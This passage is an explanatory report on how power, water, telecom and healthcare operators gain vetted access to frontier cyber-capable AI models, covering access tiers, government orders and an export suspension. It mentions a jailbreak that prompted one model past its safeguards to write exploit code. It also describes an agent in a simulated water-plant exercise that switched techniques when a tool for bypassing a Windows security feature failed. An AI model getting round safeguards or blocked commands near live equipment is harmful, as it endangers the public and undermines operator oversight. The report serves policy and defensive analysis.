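# Security requirements for power, water, telecom and healthcare operators that adopt frontier AI

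## Who are these operators, and what do they use frontier AI for?

Power companies, water utilities, telephone carriers and hospitals run services that the public cannot do without for long, and software controls much of their equipment. During 2025 and 2026, frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models available at the time) became very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. They also became good at writing exploits, the code or procedures that use a vulnerability to break in. An operator with such a model can look for its own vulnerabilities before an intruder does. It also takes on new risks, because someone may steal its access to the model, and the model itself may do damage when used near machinery. AI developers have begun to set security conditions for operators that want access, in addition to each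 sector's existing rules.

### What makes an operator critical

A 2001 United States statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists 16 sectors that fit this definition, including energy, water and wastewater, communications, and healthcare and public health.

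Membership in a listed sector is a weak indicator of how much harm an organisation's failure would cause. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Homeland Security's early database of national assets had grown to 77,069 entries by 2006, including local petting zoos. The department's later list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the nation or a region had 1,404 entries in May 2021. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so federal programmes often depend on the owners' willingness to spend money and report break-ins. Many operators are small. According to HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, water utilities in smaller communities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals run pumps, valves and turbines without a security team that could use frontier AI.

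Developers that limit access to a model have tended to consider the software as much as the organisation. A codebase, the source code behind a program, is consequential if a successful attack on it would hurt a great many people. A flaw in a utility's own code, such as the scripts that carry meter readings into the billing system or the custom logic in its pump controllers, exposes that utility and its customers. A vendor's control software may run in hundreds of utilities, so a single flaw in it would expose them all.

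*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, estimates that for most partners in that programme, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A vendor with 400 customers, each serving 250,000 people, reaches 100 million, far more than a utility that serves a town of 50,000. The small utility still benefits if the vendor finds and repairs a flaw, but only once somebody installs the repair at the plant.

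### Information technology and operational technology

Every operator runs both information technology (IT), which handles the organisation's data, and operational technology (OT), which monitors or controls physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

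| Operator | An example of IT | An example of OT |
|---|---|---|
| Power utility | Customer billing | Controllers that open and close breakers in a substation |
| Water plant | Email and work orders | Controllers that start pumps and dose chemicals |
| Phone network | Subscriber accounts | Power and cooling controls at a cell tower |
| Hospital | Patient records | Ventilation controls for the operating theatres |

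The hospital has an entry in the last column because NIST counts building automation as OT, and a ventilation fault in an operating theatre can harm a patient.

IT staff usually worry most about the confidentiality and integrity of data, and a short delay or a reboot does little harm. OT staff put human safety first and the continuity of the physical process second, and NIST warns that even momentary downtime in OT may be unacceptable. An intruder in OT can change an alarm threshold, or feed false readings to the control room so that staff take the wrong action.

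Isolation used to give OT some protection. Older equipment ran proprietary software on specialised hardware and had few outside connections. Operators have since connected their plants to corporate networks and bought equipment that uses standard operating systems and network protocols. This makes remote work and data collection easier, but a flaw in a widely used operating system that might once have affected only office computers can now affect substations too.

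### Why OT is slow to patch

A patch is a software update that closes a vulnerability. An office laptop often installs one overnight, but patching the controller of a working substation takes more steps. The vendor has to confirm the flaw, write the fix and test it. The utility then tests the fix again on its own configuration, because a change that works elsewhere may disrupt the timing of a particular process. Next, the utility must schedule an outage, which NIST says owners of operational technology (OT) have to plan days or weeks ahead. A crew may have to drive to a remote site to install the patch, and the system may then need revalidation, a fresh check that it still does its job correctly.

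The age of the equipment makes this worse. NIST puts the typical life of office equipment at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. An OT component may still be in use after its operating system stops receiving patches. Old controllers may also lack the memory for added protections such as encryption or error logging.

Operators often cannot act alone, either. Sometimes only one vendor can service a system, and a utility that installs another company's security product without that vendor's approval can lose its support. Power Magazine's *Project Glasswing* lists regulatory approval as another hurdle for power companies and puts the time between discovering a flaw and installing a patch at months or years. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, also reports that known flaws can go unpatched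 for years. In telecom, patching a device on a cell tower is harder than running a software update, according to Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*.

Power Magazine suggests that AI-written patches could greatly shorten these delays. That seems right for the time spent writing code, but fixes must still wait for the next planned outage, and writing them faster may only lengthen the queue. In the meantime, an operator can limit the damage, for instance by isolating the vulnerable controller from the rest of the network or allowing only approved programs to run.

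### Three uses, with different risks

Operators and their suppliers use frontier AI in at least three ways, and a rule that suits one use may be useless for another.

**Searching one's own code and networks for vulnerabilities.** The Japanese industrial group Hitachi (2026) announced in June that its cybersecurity centre would use Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, to find and repair flaws in the software it builds for infrastructure, including energy. Dragos, which makes security software for operational technology (OT), the systems that run plants, is using the same model on its own products. It is doing so partly to learn how well the model performs on OT software, because Dragos says most AI-assisted vulnerability discovery has so far focused on IT systems.

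Both companies are vendors, and an operator may benefit from this work without holding an account. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) describes a programme, launched by Anthropic in October 2026, that gives security firms, consultancies and equipment makers models and on-site engineers to find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems. Whoever does the searching, the rules have to cover who may use the model, which systems it may probe, and where the findings go, since a list of a water plant's unrepaired vulnerabilities would be valuable to attackers.

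**Office and engineering work** includes writing code, reviewing documents and drafting clinical notes. Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper turns to AI for forecasting* (2026) reported in September that Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, plans to use Google's AI tools to plan more precisely for weather, electricity demand and finances. The plan does not involve searching for security flaws, and the forecasts do not directly control equipment.

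The risks in this kind of work come mostly from the information staff give the model. A clinician who asks a model to draft a note gives it a patient's details, and an engineer who asks for help with a network diagram may give it a map of the control system. Staff may do this without telling anyone. The security company CrowdStrike found more than 1,800 AI applications running across its customers' systems, many without the security team's approval, according to Power Magazine. Accuracy matters too, but a person can normally check a forecast or a draft before anyone relies on it.

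**Agents or models connected to live operations.** An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools. The clearest example so far used a simulated plant instead of a live one. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how, in summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, connected the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model to a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders replay a known attacker's methods to see what their defences miss. The researchers built tools that the model could call and gave it instructions in plain English. They estimated that it reconstructed an attack in three hours, compared with several weeks without it.

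In that experiment, the researchers supplied a tool for getting past a Windows security feature, but the tool sometimes failed. In one run, Claude then switched to a different known technique that did the same job. A security tester would welcome that, but in a control room, an agent that looks for a way around a blocked command could be dangerous. The operator would want firm limits on which commands the agent can send and a person who must approve them.

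Some companies are interested in the live version. Hitachi and Anthropic have started joint work on what Hitachi calls Physical AI, which draws on data from its IT, OT and products, but the June announcement names no plant where a Claude model is operating.

Whether an AI tool counts as office work or live operations depends more on what it can affect than on how it was described when purchased. A tool can move from one to the other without anyone deciding that it should. If a utility feeds an AI load forecast directly into the software that schedules its generators, without human review, the forecast has become part of operations.

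### Why vulnerability search is dual-use

A capability is dual-use when it serves attack as well as defence. Vulnerability search is a clear example, because the proof that a flaw exists is often the start of an exploit. Suppose a model reads the code that handles incoming messages in a pump controller and finds that it never checks their length. To test this, the model sends an overlong message to a spare controller, which crashes. The owner can use that message as evidence of the bug, but anyone else who has it and can reach the real controller can use it to stop the pump.

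Models have quickly become better at finding vulnerabilities. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, they found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Attackers have used AI too. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents to infiltrate roughly 30 targets around the world, with AI handling most of the operation, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies … access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model* (2026). By late August 2026 there had been a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure, including one that targeted US water systems with an apparently AI-generated exploit script, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

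Anthropic hopes defenders will come out ahead, because they can search their own code first and use the models to write new software with fewer bugs. This is plausible for a web browser that updates itself within days, but much less certain for OT. A defender who finds a flaw first gains little if the patch has to wait eight months for the next outage, and the vendor's patch may reveal the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

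### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it gave to selected defenders through Project Glasswing but did not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine. Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software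 also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Axios noted at the time that firms specialising in infrastructure security had little presence in this first group. Power, water, healthcare and communications organisations joined in larger numbers only when the project expanded in June.

Anthropic held the model back because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. A developer that makes this choice has to decide which operators to trust with the model. It first needs to know whether an operator can keep the login away from criminals, notice an employee who misuses it, and protect the list of flaws the model produces. It then needs to know whether the model is safe for the operator to use, which depends on where the operator's data goes, how often the model is wrong, and which systems it can access. A rural water utility with one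 part-time IT contractor may be ruled out at the first step. A national grid company might pass that step easily but still be unable to show that the model is safe to use when it connects an agent to its breakers.

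## Who should get the most capable models first, and who decides?

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for releases, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, that are meant to give defenders an advantage over attackers. They argue that withholding one model does not keep a capability from attackers for long, because criminals can download open models that trail the best ones by some months, and a foreign intelligence service can steal a model or train its own. If defenders have had no access in the meantime, they will face tools they have never tried, a gap the researchers call an "offensive overhang."

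They also think developers usually ask what harm a capability could do in the wrong hands, and seldom ask whether a hospital or a grid company could use it safely. Developers may therefore turn away defenders who would have handled the model well.

Early access to a model helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. One proposal would give major software companies 90 days to search their own products with a new model before its wider release. Security researchers customarily give vendors time in a similar way, to fix a flaw before the researchers publish it. Ninety days is ample time to patch a web browser, but it may end before a substation's next planned outage, when operators could install a fix.

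### Three ways to release a model

The more dangerous a model is, the more tightly its developer should restrict access to it. If the model's hacking skills are modest, the researchers recommend promoting access, which means releasing it openly and helping defenders to adopt it. For a more capable model, they recommend managing access, so that organisations the developer has checked get more access than the public. A large cloud company might get the model with hardly any safeguards. A small security firm might get a version that can prove a flaw exists but will not plan an attack, and everyone else would get the ordinary product. If a model would give a petty criminal the abilities of a national intelligence service, they recommend denying access by default, with a few exceptions.

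Tighter control has drawbacks for defenders. Managed access requires staff to check applicants and software to enforce the limits, and legitimate users have to wait while they are checked. Denial by default shuts out nearly every small operator and makes the few organisations with access obvious targets for thieves.

Project Glasswing began close to denial by default, with about 50 organisations. In June 2026 Anthropic moved to something more like managed access when it released one underlying model in two forms (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement and gives unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government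 partners and corporate partners.

### Criticality and maturity

When a developer has a limited number of places, the researchers suggest ranking applicants by criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on the organisation, either because many others run its software or because it keeps an essential service going. Maturity is how well the organisation can use the model and protect it, including its security record, its monitoring, and whether it has people with the time and skill to put a new tool to work.

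The table places four kinds of organisation on these measures. The placements are rough, and an individual company could land elsewhere.

| Organisation | Criticality | Maturity | Sensible route to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large grid operator | High: millions of people lose power, and water and phone service may follow | Fairly high in IT, lower in the control room | Its own access, starting with office systems and its own code |
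| Small water utility | High for its town, low by number of people | Low: perhaps one part-time IT contractor | Through a vendor or a managed security provider, a firm that runs security for others |
| Hospital chain | High: an outage can delay urgent care in several cities | Mixed: a central security team, but many old devices | Its own access for the central team |
| OT vendor | High: one flaw can reach hundreds of plants | High: it wrote the code and can repair it | Among the first to get access |

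It is hard to decide whether a small water utility should get early access. It needs help because nobody watches its logs and its equipment is old, but those same weaknesses would make it bad at securing a powerful model. Many needy operators will have this problem, since much of what shows that an operator needs help also shows that its security is immature.

The researchers put critical organisations with low maturity in their top priority group. But they also say that nobody should get advanced capabilities without a reasonable security record, staff who can oversee the model's use and some experience of resolving incidents. Both recommendations can be followed only if such an operator benefits from the model without direct access to it. A vendor could use the model to search a pump controller's code, or a managed security provider could use it on behalf of 200 utilities. For the most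 dangerous models, the researchers suggest that a government body run the model itself, simulate attacks on a utility's network and give the utility the results.

A small operator may also lose little by waiting for the most capable models. In several well-known attacks on infrastructure, the intruders exploited insecure settings rather than unknown flaws. Colonial Pipeline, the American fuel company that criminals attacked in 2021, had a remote login that required only a password. The attackers who reached Israeli water systems in 2020 found remote controls exposed to the internet with weak authentication. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, warns that attention to frontier models may crowd out basic work such as fixing these weaknesses. For a utility with one contractor, closing such a login should probably come before applying for Mythos.

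### How Anthropic chose its partners in June 2026

According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan in the spring to widen the programme by giving Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. The White House cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

On 2 June, after several weeks of work with partners and the US government, Anthropic announced a larger expansion that would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Their industries included power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic said a successful attack on any of the new partners' codebases could be catastrophic. For most of the partners, it estimated that such an attack could affect 100 million people, so that figure does not seem to have been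 a minimum for entry.

A test based on codebases favours vendors, and Anthropic said that many of the new partners were companies or nonprofits whose code many other organisations rely on. The test is little help to a utility that buys nearly all its software. Giving vendors priority is a defensible way to allocate 150 places, but it means Anthropic defines criticality more narrowly than the researchers do, since they also count running an essential service.

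Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. The June announcement did not list those requirements, name the 150 organisations or explain how Anthropic arrived at its estimate of 100 million. A hospital chain preparing for the next round could not tell from the announcement whether to commission an outside audit, buy hardware login keys for its staff or just sign a formal statement that it complies.

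Anthropic said that later rounds would give priority to more providers of essential infrastructure, to maintainers of critical open-source software and to safety testers. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 firms had access in early June, so nearly all of those defenders still lacked it.

### What the US government decides

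President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day of Anthropic's announcement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the government help choose who gets early access, but only if the developer agrees to take part.

The scheme begins with a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses it to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then select those partners together, with the stated aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical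 infrastructure. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Even a favoured power company may wait up to a month while only the government and the developer have the model. The delay could be worth it if government testers find a dangerous weakness in the safeguards, but the company cannot use the new model to search its own code during the wait.

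The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. A developer that ignores the framework does not violate the order, and a utility does not need a federal permit to use a covered model.

In a separate part on small operators, the order gave CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, 30 days to issue directives and guidance, partly to ease access to security tools for state and local authorities and for operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Those tools may include covered frontier models "where appropriate", so CISA can decide that a simpler tool would serve a rural hospital better. The order provides no new money for the hospitals. It tells the White House budget office to look for existing grants, but these are for applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities.

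On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse the order called for to coordinate finding and patching flaws, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). There is less evidence of progress on access for small operators. S&P Global reports that the power industry association APPA has started a programme to help local utilities assess and improve their security. This is useful, but it is not the same as access to a model. Cybersecurity Dive described the order as a major test for a diminished CISA.

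The White House has a framework for choosing trusted partners but has not published it. On 3 August, it said it had finished the framework by the deadline but would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over the text with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to three people familiar with the discussions, and that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A water utility or hospital outside the process therefore had no way to learn what would make it a trusted partner.

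### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

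The models were three days old, and researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. It identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. It tested older and weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, the government was also worried because a China-linked group had reportedly gained access to Mythos 5.

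Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about jailbreaks (techniques that get past a model's safeguards).

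Few operators can have suffered much from the order, because hardly any could have come to depend on Mythos 5 in three days. It would have been much more disruptive a year into a contract. An operator using the model to search its code every quarter could wait two weeks, but one using it to investigate a break-in could not.

The cause was also unrelated to any operator's behavior. Mythos 5's partners lost access to it as well because of a problem with the safeguards on Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 was meant to have fewer safeguards. A hospital chain could therefore lose its access on a Friday evening even if it met every security requirement.

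The directive covered foreign nationals working inside the United States. Even if Anthropic had been able to keep the models available, a utility whose control engineer held a foreign passport would have had to deny that engineer access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

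The restored Fable 5 was slightly worse at ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and the system passed those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An operator that has built a procedure around a model should expect to retest that procedure after a similar interruption.

A contract with a second American developer would have given operators only partial protection. In the same weeks, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited the preview of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the US government had approved. Older models are a more dependable fallback. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in the Amazon report, though those flaws were fairly simple and a harder search might well need the newest model.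 Operators can also keep the model's findings and their own test scripts on their own systems, so that they can continue repairs if a suspension stops new searches.

### Operators outside the United States

On 2 June, Glasswing expanded to more than 15 countries, and Anthropic promised to expand it much further. Ten days later, the directive singled out foreign operators. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, it went to a set of US organisations first. On 30 June, with the controls lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for the wider group of domestic and international partners. A European power company that was a full member of the programme could therefore wait longer for access than an American one.

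That company would still have depended on US government decisions if it had chosen OpenAI. OpenAI has its own trusted access programme and a cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved defenders. But to join the GPT-5.6 preview in June, a European operator needed approval from both OpenAI and the US government. Wingrove and Metz do not name the approved partners, so it is unclear from their report whether any were European. OpenAI said it would make the model more widely available in the following weeks.

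The US framework is unpublished, and Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond.

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office in Brussels can demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate it. These powers do not give an operator such as a Dutch water company the right to use the model.

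RUSI expects such episodes to push governments towards models they control. It points to the European Commission's technological sovereignty package and to a British industry coalition, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Other countries may turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Nobody can switch off a copy that a utility runs on its own servers, but the utility would give up some capability and have to vet the model itself.

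### Objections to choosing in this way

Private companies are deciding which essential services get the most capable models first. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse an excluded organisation has. The counterargument is that someone had to choose, because in early June Anthropic knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for a general release. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access. But the need to choose does not justify withholding the criteria from applicants, and Anthropic has some sympathy with this view. It wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and a lasting, transparent process that gives defenders certainty about access.

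Critics also say that the arrangements favour large companies. Among AI developers, the advantage comes from having seen the government's framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from left and right wants the text published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Firms that supply operators can gain a similar advantage. An OT vendor inside Glasswing can win business from a smaller rival with equally good engineers by telling a utility that it has searched its products for vulnerabilities with the best model available.

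The case for favouring big vendors is their reach, which seems a good reason to give them the first few hundred places. That reason weakens as the programme grows, because the remaining applicants will be smaller and flaws in their systems will mostly affect their own customers. The researchers who favour differential access concede that badly designed tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

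RUSI's strongest complaint is that decisions about access are moving out of public view. It calls this securitisation, in which officials treat an issue as so urgent a threat that a small group may settle it without the usual debate. Its main example is the classified threshold. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* offers a further sign, relaying a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carries out the order.

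Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. A benchmark that measures how well a model attacks real systems would be a useful guide for attackers, and developers could tune their models to score just below a published threshold. There is less reason to hide the conditions for becoming a trusted partner. Publishing a requirement for, say, secure logins, activity records and a named person in charge would give an attacker almost no help, and a rural hospital could use it to plan next year's budget. RUSI proposes a similar approach, in which governments and developers would first agree on minimum disclosure, including what triggers a review and what a trusted designation requires, and formal standards would follow.

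Without shared standards, each developer also has to bargain with the government on its own. Anthropic was in a weak position to do so in June, because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. RUSI fears that governments can then reshape what companies offer, one company at a time. An operator's access would then depend partly on its supplier's relationship with the White House.

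## How do AI developers check an operator before granting access?

In June 2026, a hospital chain could not find out what Anthropic would require before granting it access to a Mythos model. Much of this became public on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with an older scheme for security teams and published the entry conditions. OpenAI and Google run similar trusted access programmes, in which they check organisations before giving them models, or looser safeguards, that the public does not get. Neither has published as much as Anthropic about how it decides.

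Much everyday security work needs no approval. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, any customer can use the company's public models to review code, look for vulnerabilities in its own source code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. The models' safeguards interfere when a hospital wants to take apart a malicious program found on a server, or when a utility wants to prove that a suspected flaw in its billing system is exploitable. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public models block most such work because it is dual-use.

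### Anthropic's three tiers

Before October, Glasswing members could use Mythos models, while other vetted teams had a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. The merged programme has three access tiers, all of which include the latest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The tiers differ in how much the safeguards allow, so a small water company in the lowest tier will have more requests refused than a bank's professional attack team using the same models.

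The higher tiers are mainly for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission, and red teaming, a broader exercise in which they imitate a real attacker. The table shows the conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection of intruders, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
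| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| User limit | None by default; an individual's approval covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work, statement of security controls | The same, plus proof of a security programme and a competent team, or a testing firm's credentials | In-depth review, including authority to test such systems and a list of work that Red Team Access cannot do |
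| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Some activities are off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable) and damage in the physical world. These bans are reasonable, but they could also rule out legitimate tests of plant equipment. For example, an owner might deliberately crash a spare pump controller on a workbench to find out whether a crash is possible, which closely resembles denial of service. Anthropic's published conditions leave unclear whether such tests are allowed, so an operator planning them would benefit from asking in its application.

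### From application to withdrawal

An organisation applies once through an online Verification Portal, and an owner or administrator of its account must submit the application. The approval covers only that account. Claude, the ordinary product, and Claude Console, which programmers use to connect software to the models, have separate accounts, and Anthropic treats each account as a separate organisation. A power company whose generation and distribution arms hold separate accounts would therefore need two approvals.

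Anthropic then verifies the business, which gives its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying on its behalf needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Independent researchers go through only the personal check, and they can get only Defense Access.

The applicant also describes what its team does and how it will use Claude. It makes an attestation, a formal statement that it has certain security controls, such as multi-factor login. Defense Access requires nothing more, so a utility does not have to send a certificate, an audit report or a list of its staff.

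Red Team Access requires documents, and these depend on who is applying. A company with its own red team has to prove that it runs a security programme. It can use any of the following:

- the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report
- a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security
- a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines whether controls worked over a period of time
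- a scheme at least a year old that pays outsiders for reporting flaws

The company names the team and its leader, gives a rough headcount, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that the testers are competent by providing professional certifications, published work or a redacted report from an earlier test.

An outside testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or an accreditation from CREST, a body that certifies testing companies. A small firm without any of these can still qualify if it registered at least a year ago, publishes information about its testing services and employs at least two certified testers. It must also provide a contract, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months.

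After accepting the terms and submitting the application, the applicant cannot edit or cancel it. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. By December it had switched to the separate targets in the table and acknowledged that high demand was slowing Red Team reviews. An applicant that requests a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits.

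Anthropic may refuse an organisation because it cannot confirm who the organisation is, or because the organisation's main business is not defending against attacks. In October, Anthropic also listed three other considerations: the legal environment in which an applicant works, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, and the risk that someone could compel access. The last could matter to a state-owned utility in a country whose government can order companies to hand over their logins. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and can keep using the public models in the meantime.

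After approval, most business customers still have to turn on access themselves. In Claude Console, an administrator creates or picks a workspace, which is a separate area with its own members and settings, adds the people who need access and turns the tier on there. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator does this through staff roles. In Console, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the user limit, so a company with 12 administrators has 13 of its 25 Specialized places left for the people who do the testing. If the company exceeds the limit, every workspace loses access until the company is back under it. In the two higher tiers, a company can add only members of the team it named in its application.

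Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Under the published procedure, an operator that is refused access can reapply but has no separate appeal. An operator could therefore lose access because Anthropic misread a request, which is another reason to keep a fallback.

### What is different for power, water, telecom and healthcare operators

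Anthropic tells operators that Defense Access suits most of them and that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them for Specialized Access. The tier depends on the security work they do. A grid company that reads logs, investigates intrusions and confirms flaws needs fewer safeguards lifted than a penetration testing firm that breaks into grid companies' systems, no matter how many people rely on the grid company for power.

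This is a change from June, when Anthropic picked new Glasswing partners largely by how many people an attack on their code could harm. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier without fresh approval for current models. Two power companies that do the same defensive work may therefore sit two tiers apart because one of them joined Glasswing in the summer.

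For an operator with its own red team, sector security rules that already bind it can stand in for the ISO certificate or the auditor's report. Many utilities have never bought either, so this saves them months. Such an operator must also supply one extra item, its listing in its sector's registry. For a North American power company, the rules and registry would most likely be the mandatory grid security standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and NERC's public register of the companies that must follow them.

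Accepting a regulatory obligation in place of an ISO certificate is reasonable where a regulator audits compliance, as happens under the grid standards. Elsewhere, the obligation is weaker evidence than a certificate, because it shows that a rule applies to the company but not that an auditor has examined it. The registry requirement could also be a problem for the smallest distribution utilities, which NERC does not register, though few of them have a red team.

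Specialized Access is for organisations that test systemically important infrastructure. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. It does not name the agency or the criteria. A European grid company that wants to test its own control rooms with fewer restrictions would need the US government's approval as well as Anthropic's, as European operators needed US approval for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview in June. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

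The boundary between the two upper tiers is unclear. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing in general, while Specialized Access covers penetration testing of critical infrastructure. A utility's test of its billing system clearly falls under Red Team Access. A test of its substation controllers seems to fall under Specialized Access, but applicants for that tier have to list what they could not do with Red Team Access. It therefore makes sense for a utility to get Red Team Access first, record the legitimate requests that Claude refuses, and, if there are many, use the record as evidence when applying for Specialized Access.

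Publicly owned operators in the United States may have another way to get access. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified public sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud region for government work. The teams still apply through the Cyber Verification Program. A city-owned water department might well qualify, though the announcement mostly refers to agencies.

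### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

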